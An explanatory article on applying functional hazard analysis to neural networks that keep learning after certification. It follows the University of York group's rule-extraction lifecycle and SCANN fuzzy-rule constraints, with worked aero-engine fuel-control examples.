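# Functional hazard analysis for neural networks that meet novel inputs and keep learning after certification

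## What functional hazard analysis is, and why learning networks strain it

Functional hazard analysis (FHA) is a systematic study of how each function of a system could fail, what would follow, and how severe the consequences would be. Engineers do it early in design, often before deciding whether hardware, software or a person will perform each function, and use the results to set safety requirements for the system. The method is routine in civil aviation and common in defence. In the early 2000s, a group at the University of York proposed extending it to artificial neural networks, including those that keep learning after they enter service.

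A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm to people, property or the environment. An engine running too hot is a hazard, and the fire that may follow is an accident. Severity is how bad the outcome would be, which engineers grade separately from how likely it is. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To get it, the developer of a safety-critical system typically has to submit a safety case. *Building a Preliminary Safety Case*, by Kelly, Bate and colleagues, defines this as the document or documents presenting the argument that the system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. Developers used to leave the safety case until the end of a project, and risked finding a flaw in the argument that only a redesign could fix. Kelly and colleagues recommend starting it at the requirements stage. They cite a UK defence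 standard that calls for a preliminary version once the developer has defined and reviewed the system requirements, an interim one after initial system design and preliminary validation, and an operational one just before service.

The severity classes below come from *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) system safety guidance for makers of large aeroplanes. The probabilities are order-of-magnitude figures.

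| Class | Typical effect | Highest allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers at most | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, or distress and possibly injuries among passengers | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
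| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

"Hazardous" is the name of one class here, and is much narrower than "hazard". A probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour means one occurrence in a billion hours. The FAA's equivalent standard in words is that the condition should not be expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of that type. The FAA also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it treats all these figures as a supplement to engineering judgement.

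### One engine function, step by step

For example, an engine's electronic controller might command the thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's airflow forward to help slow an aircraft after landing.

The analyst begins by naming the function and the phases of flight in which it matters. Here the function is to deploy the reverser when the pilot asks for it on the ground, and the phases run from take-off to taxi. The analyst then asks what happens if the output is missing, comes when nobody wants it, or is wrong. The UK Ministry of Defence's how-to guide, *Functional Safety Analysis*, has a longer list that includes degraded performance, bad timing, human error and the hazards of normal operation.

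If the output is missing, the reverser stays shut after touchdown. The wheel brakes still work but the landing roll is longer, which might be minor on a long dry runway and major on a short wet one. If the output is wrong, the reverser might open fully on one engine and halfway on the other, pulling the aircraft to one side at speed, which an analyst might call hazardous. These gradings are illustrations. Kelly and colleagues note that even a transient error that deploys the reverser in flight can be catastrophic, and they point to the loss of a Lauda Air Boeing 767.

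The severity determines the safety requirement. For deployment in flight, the requirement would be roughly that no single failure may cause it and that the probability from all causes together must be on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The designers then have to find a way to comply, perhaps with an independent lock that releases only when the wheels carry the aircraft's weight. Kelly and colleagues use a looser limit in their example, 10⁻⁶ failures per flight hour, but it applies to the engine control system as a whole and not to one failure condition.

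The same failure can belong to different severity classes depending on circumstances. In the Ministry of Defence's worked table, losing the ability to decelerate on landing is catastrophic if the crew has no warning, because the aircraft overruns the runway at high speed. The failure is hazardous if the crew can pick a more suitable airport and alert the emergency services, and it has no safety effect if it happens while taxiing and the crew can steer clear of obstacles. The effect of a failure also depends on how long it lasts. Kelly and colleagues explain that a momentary error in fuel demand is unlikely to overheat an engine, because so much metal takes time to heat up, but a permanent error could.

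Functional hazard analysis is difficult even for ordinary controllers. In *Functional hazard analysis for highly integrated aerospace systems*, Wilkinson and Kelly (1998) reported that published examples mostly dealt with functions whose effects were easy to see, while at the level of the engine controller the overall effects of a failure were "far from obvious". They proposed remedies but described them as partial.

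FHA is also only the first step in a sequence. In a preliminary system safety assessment, engineers check whether a proposed design could meet the requirements, and refine the requirements where necessary. In the system safety assessment, during implementation and testing, they gather evidence that the built system meets them. They then assemble the argument for the certifying authority in a safety case.

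Civil aviation calls the method functional hazard *assessment*. The term comes from ARP4761, a recommended practice that the engineering society SAE International first issued in 1996. The current edition is *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023). According to Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*, an article by a software vendor, the new edition splits the assessment in two, one for functions of the aircraft and one for functions of its systems. Both assessments consider failures of functions, and the FAA describes the method as concerned with operational vulnerabilities rather than implementation details.

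In *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (2007, first published online in 2006), Zeshan Kurd, Tim Kelly and Jim Austin of the York group apply FHA at a lower level, to individual rules inside the software. For example, an analyst asks what would happen if a rule for adding fuel lost one of its conditions. This extends the aviation practice considerably, but the difference can be easy to miss because both methods are abbreviated FHA.

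### What a trained network changes

An artificial neural network is a program made of many small arithmetic units in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The result goes to units in the next layer. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by comparing the network's outputs on a set of examples with the desired outputs and adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the error. The trained network also produces outputs for inputs that were not among the examples. Kurd, Kelly and Austin list this ability to generalise among the reasons industry wants networks, along with the ability to learn a task that nobody can fully specify.

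An invented unit from a fuel controller shows the arithmetic. Its inputs, scaled from 0 to 1, are the power demanded and the turbine temperature. The weights are 1.5 and −2.0, the constant is 0.1, and f replaces any negative sum with zero. With power at 0.8 and temperature at 0.5, the sum is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.1, so the output is 0.3 units of extra fuel. At a temperature of 0.7, the sum is −0.1 and the output is zero. An engineer can see from this that the unit adds no extra fuel when the engine is hot. In a network with hundreds of units, though, each weight affects many outputs, and an engineer can no longer read the rules from the weights. Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), complain that the behaviour of typical networks is scattered incomprehensibly across their weights.

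The top-level FHA still applies to learning networks. Too much fuel for too long can overheat an engine whether the command comes from a network or from hand-written code, and the FAA notes that failure conditions at the level of the aeroplane do not depend on how engineers implement the function. The difficulty comes later, when engineers have to show that the controller meets the requirement. With conventional software, they can compare the code with a specification that is meant to be complete, but Kurd, Kelly and Austin describe a network's requirements as intentionally incomplete, since the point of learning is to supply what the engineers could not write down.

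So no document describes how the network behaves on a novel input, one that appeared in neither the training data nor the certification evidence. The weights determine that behaviour, and anyone can compute the output for an input they have thought of, but the analyst has no description that shows which of the unconsidered inputs lead to too much fuel. The Ministry of Defence's guide warns that the value of the analysis depends on the quality of the functional description, and that the list of hazards may be incomplete if the description leaves out subsidiary or non-obvious functions.

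Redundancy, the usual remedy for unreliable parts, doesn't help much either. In the controller that Kelly and colleagues describe, a voting device compares the outputs of three or more identical components and can take a persistently faulty one out of service. This protects against random breakdowns but not against design errors, which every copy shares. A bad response to a novel input is like a design error, because three copies of one trained network will give the same wrong answer. Such errors also lack the kind of failure rate that engineers record for valves and circuit boards and use to calculate a figure like 10⁻⁹.

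Learning in service adds a separate difficulty, because it changes the item that the engineers assessed. Suppose that a sample collected in flight sets the invented unit's target at 0.5 units of extra fuel, not 0.3, for a temperature of 0.5. The learning algorithm moves the temperature weight from −2.0 to −1.6, which gives exactly that output. But at a temperature of 0.7 the sum is now 1.2 − 1.12 + 0.1, so the unit calls for 0.18 units of extra fuel in a hot engine, where before it called for none, even though no sample specified that change. A real network has far more weights to adjust, and a good training method would try to limit such side effects, but the same mechanism makes generalisation possible.

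The standard sequence of assessments has no obvious place for learning after certification. SAE International says ARP4761A usually applies to new designs, or to existing designs affected by a change, and leaves products already in service to ARP5150A and ARP5151A. The FAA wants evidence that a catastrophic condition will not occur in aeroplanes that match the approved design. An engine controller that adjusts its own weights between flights no longer matches the design the authority examined, unless the approval somehow covered the adjustments.

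Better networks have not removed these difficulties. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), describes the traditional safety argument as a proof that the system operates deterministically and that this operation is safe across all its functionality. A network with frozen weights can meet the first requirement, since the same input always gives the same output. Proof that its operation is safe across all its functionality is still missing, and the IET concludes that developers will need alternative safety arguments to make up for this.

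### Advisory roles, and the York claim

Around 2000, the practical response was to keep networks away from final decisions. Citing Lisboa's 2001 review of industrial uses for the UK Health and Safety Executive, Kurd and Kelly list medicine, industrial process control and defence as areas that already used safety-related networks. They add that these systems had only advisory roles, because nobody had yet produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. In medicine, for example, a network might suggest a diagnosis to the doctor responsible for making it.

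The standards of the time were consistent with this, according to the York authors. They report that IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, then allowed neural networks in safety-critical systems only at safety integrity level 1, the lowest of its levels of required rigour. Its few recommendations on artificial intelligence included the "safety bag", an external monitor that keeps a system from entering an unsafe state.

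Researchers had tried to do better by raising performance, for example by training several networks differently for the same task and combining them, which brought error rates down to very low levels. The York group did not accept this as a safety argument, because each network was still a black box and a test set gives only an overall error figure, without showing which hazards remain. They were just as sceptical of arguments from process, in which developers document that they followed the right procedures without showing how the network's behaviour became safer. They wanted an argument about the behaviour itself, of the kind an authority would expect for conventional software.

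Kurd, Kelly and Austin proposed using a network that lets engineers extract its contents as rules, and carrying out the hazard analysis on those rules. They claim that FHA can then "provide assurance for dealing with novel inputs and all allowable adaptations during learning", including learning after certification, provided that the engineers analyse the knowledge in the network and build the necessary constraints into it. The paper lists this among potential safety arguments that it does not fully assess. The claim is strong because it covers "all" allowable adaptations. If it holds, a network could take on a role where a bad output is dangerous and keep adapting in that role.

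Other engineers and regulators would handle such networks differently. The most cautious option is to certify only a fixed network, whose parameters do not change between approved versions. Kurd and Kelly had also mentioned allowing learning during development but not in service. A developer can also ask the authority to approve certain later changes in advance, along with the method for making and checking them. Another approach bases the safety argument on a separate monitor or limit outside the network, which can trigger a safe response when something looks wrong. Some would repeat the hazard analysis during operation, because they think no analysis done before service can anticipate everything the system will encounter or how it will change.

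## Hazard analysis of the rules stored in a network

The York proposal depends on a difference between tests and rules. An engineer who tests a fuel controller at a thousand combinations of demand and temperature learns what it does at those points. If she knows that the controller adds fuel only when the turbine temperature is normal, she knows that it won't add fuel when the turbine is too hot, even in conditions nobody tested. So if a network's behaviour consists of readable rules, an analysis of those rules covers novel inputs as well as familiar ones. If engineers can also limit how the rules may change, the analysis should stay valid while the network keeps learning.

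### Four criteria for a safe network

In 2003, Kurd and Kelly set out four criteria that a network should meet before it is used in a safety-critical role. They presented the criteria in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format for safety cases that divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Their broad claim is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function, and the four criteria are the narrower claims beneath it.

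One criterion is that the network maps inputs to outputs correctly, meaning in agreement with the target function. In *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems*, the York group replaced "correctly" with "safely", so the mapping passes if engineers have removed or controlled the hazards associated with it. This test is more practical because nobody can fully write down the target function, but engineers can check the network against a list of hazards.

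Another criterion is that the network's observable behaviour must be predictable and repeatable. "Observable" refers to inputs and outputs, so the weights may change as long as responses that were safe remain safe. The invented fuel unit described earlier fails this test because a single new sample led it to add fuel to a hot engine where it had added none before. Kurd and Kelly also wanted this criterion to rule out forgetting, which can happen when a network loses old samples while learning new ones.

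The network must also tolerate faults in its inputs, such as a reading from a broken sensor. It can either detect and suppress the bad input or stay in a safe state despite it. Kurd and Kelly treat this criterion as optional because in some applications the developer can guarantee good inputs by other means. They also apply the criterion to training, where a misleading sample could move the weights into an unsafe configuration.

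Finally, the network must not produce hazardous outputs, whatever the quality of its inputs. This criterion overlaps with the one about mapping but concerns only the outputs, so engineers could meet it with a monitor or a fixed limit, without examining the inside of the network.

Kurd, Kelly and Austin link each criterion to faults (defects in the network or its inputs) and failure modes (the ways a failure appears). The table condenses their list.

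| Criterion | Faults | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe mapping | A wrong weight, an unsuitable structure, a unit that activates when it should not, or a missing or misplaced connection | A valid input gives a hazardous output, or the output jumps during a series of inputs |
| Predictable and repeatable behaviour | Learning makes a weight unsafe, adds a unit that exceeds the memory limit, slows the response, or cannot absorb the training samples | A previously safe output becomes hazardous, memory overflows, or the network responds or learns too slowly |
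| Tolerance of faulty inputs | An input outside the valid area of the data | The output is hazardous, missing or outside a safe region |
| No hazardous outputs | Any fault in the network, judged from outside | The output is hazardous, missing or outside a safe region |

The criterion for a novel input depends on whether the input lies within the valid area. If it does but never came up in training or testing, as with an unusual but genuine combination of demand and temperature, the criterion is whether the mapping is safe there. If it lies outside the valid area, as with an impossible temperature from a damaged probe, the criterion is whether the network tolerates it.

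Kurd, Kelly and Austin distrusted process arguments. As an example, they cite requirements that Austin and others drafted in 1996 for a certification standard, many of which dealt with matters such as team management and coding with formal methods. They accept process evidence where someone can explain which safety concern it addresses. Formal methods might reduce coding errors, for example, but a network without coding errors can still have learned to overfuel an engine.

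Kurd and Kelly preferred evidence about the product itself, which can come from outside or inside the network. Varying one input at a time and watching the output treats the network as a black box, and they did not consider this enough to show that the mapping from inputs to outputs is safe. They wanted a "decompositional" analysis, in which engineers work out what individual units and weights contribute. This requires a network whose parts have meanings that engineers can state.

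### How rules become a network

The York group identified hybrid neural networks as a candidate because engineers can insert rules into their structure and extract them again after training. One of the group's models builds on KBANN, a method that Towell and Shavlik developed at the University of Wisconsin (*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, 1994). Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on two problems in DNA analysis, where it classified unseen examples more accurately than methods that learned from examples alone.

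KBANN translates a set of if-then rules piece by piece. Each basic fact becomes an input unit, each intermediate conclusion a hidden unit between input and output, and each final conclusion an output unit. Heavily weighted connections run from the conditions of a rule to its conclusion. The rules have to be simple: they cannot contain variables, and no chain of rules may lead back to its own starting point. Each unit computes

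activation = 1 / (1 + e^−(net input − bias))

where the net input is the weighted sum of the incoming signals and the bias works as a threshold. If the sum is well above the bias, the activation is close to 1 and the conclusion counts as true. If it is well below, the activation is close to 0.

For example, a unit can store the rule "increase fuel if thrust demand is high and turbine temperature is normal" if each condition has a weight of 4 and the unit has a bias of 6. When both conditions hold, the sum is 8, which exceeds the bias by 2 and gives an activation of 0.88. When only one holds, the sum is 4, which falls short by 2 and gives an activation of 0.12. The unit therefore behaves like a logical "and". Towell and Shavlik report that a network built this way initially gives the same classifications as the rules.

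Learning can change a rule by changing the unit's weights and bias. If training raises the weight on thrust demand from 4 to 8 and changes nothing else, it in effect removes the temperature condition, because high demand alone now exceeds the bias by 2 and the unit is active at 0.88 even in a hot engine. If the demand weight instead stays at 4 while the temperature weight falls from 4 to −4 and the bias from 6 to 2, training inverts the condition, so the unit becomes active when demand is high and the temperature is *not* normal.

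Training can also add conditions to a rule. KBANN adds input units for facts that the rules don't mention but an expert thinks relevant, and it links units in neighbouring layers with connections whose weights start at zero. These links have no effect until training raises their weights. They let the network learn conditions that the experts forgot, so a rule can gain a condition without any change to the network's layout.

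### The W-shaped lifecycle

*A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) describes work with such networks as a cycle in which the developer inserts rules, refines them by training and extracts the result. Kurd, Kelly and Austin go through this cycle twice and add safety analysis at each stage. They draw the process as a W, with people working on rules at the top and a learning algorithm working on weights at the two bottom points. The downward strokes are rule insertion and the upward strokes are rule extraction.

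Development begins with informal requirements that everyone involved accepts as incomplete. Domain experts write down what they know as rules, while engineers carry out a preliminary hazard identification, listing the ways the function could endanger the whole system. For an engine, the list would include turbine overheating and surge, a violent disturbance of the airflow. *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, states that surge can cause loss of thrust or destroy the engine.

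Engineers then carry out the first pass of FHA on the experts' rules, before any network exists. They ask how each rule could lead to one of the listed hazards. If an expert wrote "increase fuel if thrust demand is high" and forgot about temperature, an analyst should notice at this stage that the rule can overheat the turbine, and add the missing condition. The analyst also records which rules matter most for safety, so that the training team can collect more data where a mistake would be dangerous, such as close to the temperature limit.

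The rules then go into the network, and dynamic learning starts. The algorithm adjusts the weights to fit the training data and may add hidden units that represent new rules. Between rounds of training, engineers extract the current rules and check them for hazards. This analysis is the York version of the preliminary system safety assessment. If they find a hazardous rule, they can correct it by hand or prepare new training data that steer the network away from it. They repeat the training and analysis until the network performs well enough and they have dealt with the hazards they found.

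Dynamic learning has to supply whatever the experts left out. Shavlik reports experiments in which Towell damaged a set of rules before inserting them into a network. The network lost its advantage over an ordinary one when he had added enough irrelevant conditions to make the rules half as large again, or when he had deleted a quarter of the conditions. Shavlik concluded that KBANN was better at discarding wrong information than at discovering missing knowledge. The York lifecycle starts from rules that are incomplete by design, so it relies on discovering missing knowledge, the weaker of the two abilities. The new hidden units are meant to help with this.

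After dynamic learning, engineers extract the refined rules and experts revise them. The second pass of FHA takes place at this stage. Unlike the first, it examines what each rule could become, because even if all the rules are safe as they stand, the network will keep learning in service. For a KBANN-type network, the analyst asks what would happen if a rule gained a condition, lost one or had one inverted. For the group's other type of network, which uses fuzzy rules, the analyst asks how far numerical values may move. Kurd, Kelly and Austin say the purpose is to "completely identify how rules may be allowably refined" during static learning.

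The procedure resembles the software hazard and operability study, an established technique that Kurd and Kelly had already recommended in 2003. Analysts apply a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" or "reverse", to each part of a design to help them think of failures they might otherwise miss. They can apply "add", "delete" and "invert" to the conditions of a rule in the same way.

Engineers then translate the results into limits on the network's parameters and insert the revised rules and limits into the network. Static learning can then adjust the parameters within the limits, but it cannot add units or change the structure. Kurd, Kelly and Austin argue that this learning can therefore continue in service. Operators can extract the rules again at any time to see what the network has learned, for maintenance or to find out how its environment has changed.

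This analysis assumes that the extracted rules describe the network accurately. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, found that rules extracted from trained knowledge-based networks were nearly as accurate as the networks themselves. But two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still disagree on particular inputs, and one such disagreement could matter in a hot engine. It is harder to say whether extraction works for much larger modern networks.

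### "Partial-but-safe" certification

If the requirements are incomplete, engineers may never be able to show that the network has learned the whole desired function. Kurd, Kelly and Austin propose that an authority could certify a network that performs only part of the function, provided that engineers have identified and mitigated all the hazards of that part. They call this "partial-but-safe".

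This approach separates safety from performance. A fuel controller might have learned good rules for cruising and climbing but nothing useful about some rare combination of altitude and air temperature. It could still qualify for certification if its behaviour in those conditions was harmless, and its performance there could improve in service.

The benefit of withholding output where a network has not learned the function depends on the application. A network that recommends maintenance can usually give no output without causing much harm. For an engine, a missing output can be a hazard, since a pilot who abandons a landing needs thrust at once. The York criteria list a missing output among the failure modes. Before declaring the unlearned part of the function out of scope, a developer therefore has to show that giving no output there is safe or assign that part to another controller.

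Limits that make a network safer can reduce its performance. Kurd and Kelly warned in 2003 that making a network safe might require constraints so tight that it would lose the adaptability it was chosen for.

### One fuel rule and its variants

The following example, which does not come from the York papers, illustrates the second pass of FHA. It uses the rule "increase fuel if thrust demand is high and turbine temperature is normal", and assumes for simplicity that demand is either high or low and temperature is either normal or too high.

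Learning could leave each of the rule's two conditions unchanged, delete it or invert it. This gives nine possible versions of the rule, including the original.

| Demand condition | Temperature condition | The changed rule adds fuel when | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Deleted | Demand is high, at any temperature | Overheated turbine |
| Kept | Inverted | Demand is high and the turbine is too hot | Overheated turbine, and too little thrust from a healthy engine |
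| Deleted | Kept | Temperature is normal, at any demand | Thrust that nobody requested |
| Inverted | Kept | Demand is low and temperature is normal | Unrequested thrust, and too little when the pilot needs it |
| Deleted | Deleted | Always | Unrequested thrust and an overheated turbine |
| Deleted | Inverted | The turbine is too hot, at any demand | Overheated turbine, and too little thrust from a healthy engine |
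| Inverted | Deleted | Demand is low, at any temperature | Unrequested thrust and an overheated turbine |
| Inverted | Inverted | Demand is low and the turbine is too hot | Overheated turbine, and too little thrust when the pilot needs it |

An analyst would grade each hazard by severity, trace it to the weights that could produce it, and limit those weights to prevent it. In the numerical version of the rule, for instance, the limit would have to keep the demand weight well below 6, the value of the bias, so that high demand could never activate the unit by itself.

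In this example, all eight changes are hazardous. The analyst can forbid them all, which makes the rule safe but prevents learning in service from altering its logic. The network could still adjust how strongly the rule responds, within limits. Kurd and Kelly described this trade-off, and it is probably the right outcome for a rule whose conditions are meant to protect the engine.

Suppose the rule has a third condition, that the air entering the engine is cold. Cold air is denser, so the engine needs more fuel to make use of it. Each of the three conditions can stay, disappear or turn into its opposite, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions, 26 of which differ from the original.

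Two constraints reduce the 26 versions to two that the analyst must examine individually. Requiring the rule to keep its turbine temperature condition excludes 18, and requiring it to keep its demand condition excludes another six. In the two that remain, learning has deleted or inverted the cold-air condition. If learning deletes it, the rule also adds fuel in warm air, though still only when demand is high and the turbine temperature is normal, and the analyst might well permit that. If learning inverts it, the rule no longer adds fuel in cold air. Whether that is dangerous depends on whether another rule supplies the fuel, which the analyst can't tell from this rule alone.

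### How the versions multiply

The figure of 26 leaves out added conditions, which Kurd, Kelly and Austin also tell the analyst to consider. Suppose the network has ten inputs that could serve as conditions, and the rule currently uses three of them. Each of the ten could be absent from the rule, present or present in inverted form, so this one rule has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions.

The number of versions also multiplies across rules. Even without added conditions, two rules with three conditions each have 27 × 27 = 729 joint versions, 728 of them changed. Ten such rules have 27¹⁰, or about 206 trillion, and an analyst checking one per second would need more than six million years. Ten is a small number of rules. Shavlik notes that KBANN's extracted rules usually become far more numerous when rewritten as plain lists of conditions like those in this example.

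There are too many combinations to check each one by hand, but the York method does not require that. Each constraint covers a class of changes, as the two constraints on the fuel rule showed, and a program could apply constraints to thousands of rules. If the only concern were that each fuel rule keep its temperature condition, ten rules would need ten constraints.

Interactions between rules are harder to analyse. Suppose the controller has the original two-condition fuel rule and a second rule, "reduce fuel if turbine temperature is too high". An analyst considering only the first rule might allow learning to remove its temperature condition, because the second rule will cut the fuel again if the engine gets hot. Another analyst might allow learning to restrict the second rule to low demand, because the first rule never adds fuel to a hot engine. Each decision is reasonable as long as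 the other rule stays the same. If learning makes both changes, a hot engine with high demand gets more fuel and neither rule reduces it.

Chains of rules cause a similar problem, because a change to one rule can make a later rule unsafe. For example, the network might conclude "turbine temperature is normal" when two probes both read below a limit, then use that conclusion as a condition in the fuel rule. If learning drops one of the probes from the temperature rule, the fuel rule still has both its conditions and satisfies every constraint on it. But when the remaining probe fails and reads low, the controller adds fuel to a hot engine. KBANN's rules usually have this layered form, and Towell and Shavlik list the problem among the weaknesses of hand-built rule systems, where it becomes difficult to predict every effect of changing one rule as interactions multiply.

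An analyst could trace every chain and freeze every rule that protects against a serious hazard. That would deal with both examples, but it would further restrict what the network can learn. A more flexible solution would be to state the hazard as a property of the whole rule set, such as "never add fuel when either probe reads too high", and have a program search the permitted changes for any combination that violates it. Logical rules are well suited to this kind of search. The search would still cover only the hazards that somebody had stated, and Kurd and Kelly acknowledged in 2003 that even for conventional software it is difficult to provide sufficient evidence that all hazards have been identified.

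Engineers can therefore "completely identify" allowable changes in the sense that, with a fixed structure and a finite set of conditions, they can define exactly which changes the network may make. Showing that every permitted combination of changes is safe is much more ambitious, because it also requires a complete list of hazards and an analysis of how all the rules work together. Kurd, Kelly and Austin outline a procedure that could help with this, but they don't report testing it on a real controller, so their paper offers no evidence of how large a rule set an analyst could handle.

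The York group later became less optimistic about this part of the work. SCANN (Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network) is the group's rule-based network with built-in safety constraints. In their paper on aero-engine control, Kurd and colleagues describe the hazard analysis behind it as manual and concede that its low-level limits are "impractical for safety engineers to determine for multiple-input controllers". These are numerical limits on fuzzy rules rather than deleted or inverted conditions, but additional inputs multiply the cases in both.

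## Constraints that limit what a network can learn in service

SCANN, the York group's network with built-in safety constraints, stores rules that contain adjustable numbers, so an analyst can limit how far learning moves a value. With a logical rule, the analyst can only permit or forbid a change, such as the loss of a temperature condition. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems*, Kurd and Kelly (2007) describe SCANN as a constrained version of an existing design, the fuzzy self-organising map. They claim that it "allows certified learning and generalisation for high criticality roles".

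### Fuzzy rules and the map beneath them

The condition of a fuzzy rule can be partly true, and a membership function gives the degree, from 0 to 1. Kosko (2018), in *Additive Fuzzy Systems*, uses the example of an air conditioner whose motor should run slowly if the air is cool. If air at a given temperature is cool to degree 0.7 and warm to degree 0.2, the rules for cool and warm air both contribute to the motor speed, and the rule for cool air counts for more.

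An engine controller could have the rule "if engine speed is near 60 per cent, command 22 units of fuel". The membership function for "near 60 per cent" might be a triangle that equals 1 at 60 per cent and falls linearly to 0 at 40 and 80 per cent. At 65 per cent, the condition is true to degree 0.75.

A self-organising map is a network in which each unit stores a point in the space of possible inputs. For each training sample, the algorithm finds the unit whose point is closest and moves that point, along with those of neighbouring units, towards the sample. After many samples, the points are densest where the training data are densest. In the fuzzy version, each unit holds a fuzzy rule, so training can adjust where the rule applies, how far its membership extends and what output it gives.

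Engineers can read these numbers directly, which is why the design suited the York group. Readability does not have to restrict what the system can compute. Kosko notes that a fuzzy system with enough rules can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as the designer likes. Some fuzzy systems with bell-shaped membership functions are mathematically the same as radial-basis-function networks, a standard type of neural network.

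### From an engine hazard to a limit on a rule

A limit might come, for example, from the need to avoid surge, which can destroy an engine. Kurd and colleagues describe a "surge line" that marks where surge begins across the range of engine speeds. Engineers draw a "working line" short of it as the limit of allowable behaviour. The surge margin measures how close the engine is to instability, and the paper's example objectives for normal operation set it at 6.6 per cent for both the low-pressure and high-pressure compressors. Other objectives concern turbine and jet pipe temperatures.

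These limits apply to the engine, but SCANN needs limits on its rules. For the rule at 60 per cent speed, an engineer has to work out how much fuel would use up the surge margin or overheat the turbine, and set the highest permitted value below that. The lowest permitted value has to keep the engine alight and producing enough thrust. The range might be 20 to 24 units, and the engineer then does the same for every other rule.

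The analysis also has to cover sudden jumps in the output, one of the York failure modes. A limit on a single rule's value does not prevent a jump, so the engineer has to consider how much the values of neighbouring rules can differ.

Kurd and colleagues call SCANN's constraints functional safety barriers, meaning they allow an action only when certain preconditions hold. In the fuel example, a barrier could allow an update to a rule only if the new value lies between 20 and 24. Engineers derive the bounds by hand before the network enters service. The bounds stay fixed while the network learns, even if engine conditions change enough to make the bounds wrong.

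### Why limits on the rules also limit the output

A simple piece of mathematics explains why such constraints can cover novel inputs. Kosko shows that the output of an additive fuzzy system, the most common kind, is a weighted average of the central output values of its rules. If μᵢ(x) is the membership of input x in rule i, and vᵢ is that rule's output value, then

output(x) = [μ₁(x)v₁ + … + μₙ(x)vₙ] / [μ₁(x) + … + μₙ(x)]

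Dividing each membership by the sum of all of them gives the rule's share, pᵢ(x). The shares are never negative and they add up to 1. Suppose that the engineers keep every value vᵢ between a lower limit Lᵢ and an upper limit Uᵢ. Multiplying each rule's limits by its share and adding up the results gives

p₁(x)L₁ + … + pₙ(x)Lₙ ≤ output(x) ≤ p₁(x)U₁ + … + pₙ(x)Uₙ

This inequality does not depend on the training data, so it holds for novel inputs as well as familiar ones, provided that at least one rule covers the input. It also holds however much the network has learned, as long as the values stay within their limits and the membership functions do not change. This is a property of weighted-average fuzzy systems in general, so SCANN has it if it computes its output this way. In ordinary networks, a limit on one weight does not lead so directly to a limit on the output.

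For example, two rules might be centred at 60 and 80 per cent engine speed. The engineers limit the first rule's value to between 20 and 24 units of fuel and the second's to between 28 and 33. Each rule's triangle reaches zero at the other rule's centre. At 65 per cent speed, the rules' shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the lowest possible output is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 28 = 22 and the highest is 0.75 × 24 + 0.25 × 33 = 26.25.

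| Engine speed (%) | Share of the rule at 60 | Share of the rule at 80 | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 20 | 24 |
| 65 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 22 | 26.25 |
| 70 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24 | 28.5 |
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 26 | 30.75 |
| 80 | 0 | 1 | 28 | 33 |

Suppose the rules have the values 22 and 30, which gives 24 units at 65 per cent, and a faulty sensor produces a training sample with a target of 35. A common learning method changes each rule's value by the error multiplied by the rule's share. The error is 11, so without limits the two values would become 30.25 and 32.75, and the output at 65 per cent would rise to 30.9. With the limits, the first value stops at 24 and the second still reaches 32.75, so the output is 26.2. More samples of the same kind could raise it to at most 26.25.

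The limits also bound how steeply the output changes with engine speed. The slope is steepest when the first rule is at its minimum and the second at its maximum, which gives (33 − 20) / 20 = 0.65 units of fuel per percentage point. The shallowest slope is (28 − 24) / 20 = 0.2, so between the two centres a faster engine always gets more fuel. If engine speed rises by five percentage points in a second, the fuel command rises by at most 3.25 units.

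This slope limit assumes that the rules stay the same while the engine speed changes. The update in the example moved the output from 24 to 26.2 with the engine at a constant speed, so a designer would also have to limit the size of each update. Kurd and colleagues similarly recognise that the output could spike when software replaces the bounds of a running controller, and they suggest functions that smooth the transition from the old behaviour to the new.

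The result also depends on the membership functions. If learning can move the first rule's centre anywhere between 58 and 62 per cent, and the triangles stretch to fit, the possible outputs at 65 per cent range from 21.3 to 26.9, a little beyond the original limits. An engineer can calculate this range in advance and decide whether it is acceptable. If learning can move the membership functions freely, the only remaining limit is the overall range of 20 to 33, which is probably too wide to be useful.

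### Inputs that no rule covers

In the example, the rule at 60 per cent covers speeds from 40 to 80, and the rule at 80 covers speeds from 60 to 100. At 30 per cent both memberships are zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. Depending on how the programmer handled this case, the controller might stop with an error, repeat its last output or command no fuel.

A rule can determine the whole output even where it barely applies. At 41 per cent, the first rule's membership is only 0.05, but no other rule applies, so its share is 1. The controller therefore commands between 20 and 24 units, which the engineers judged safe for an engine running at 60 per cent but which might make a much slower engine overheat or surge.

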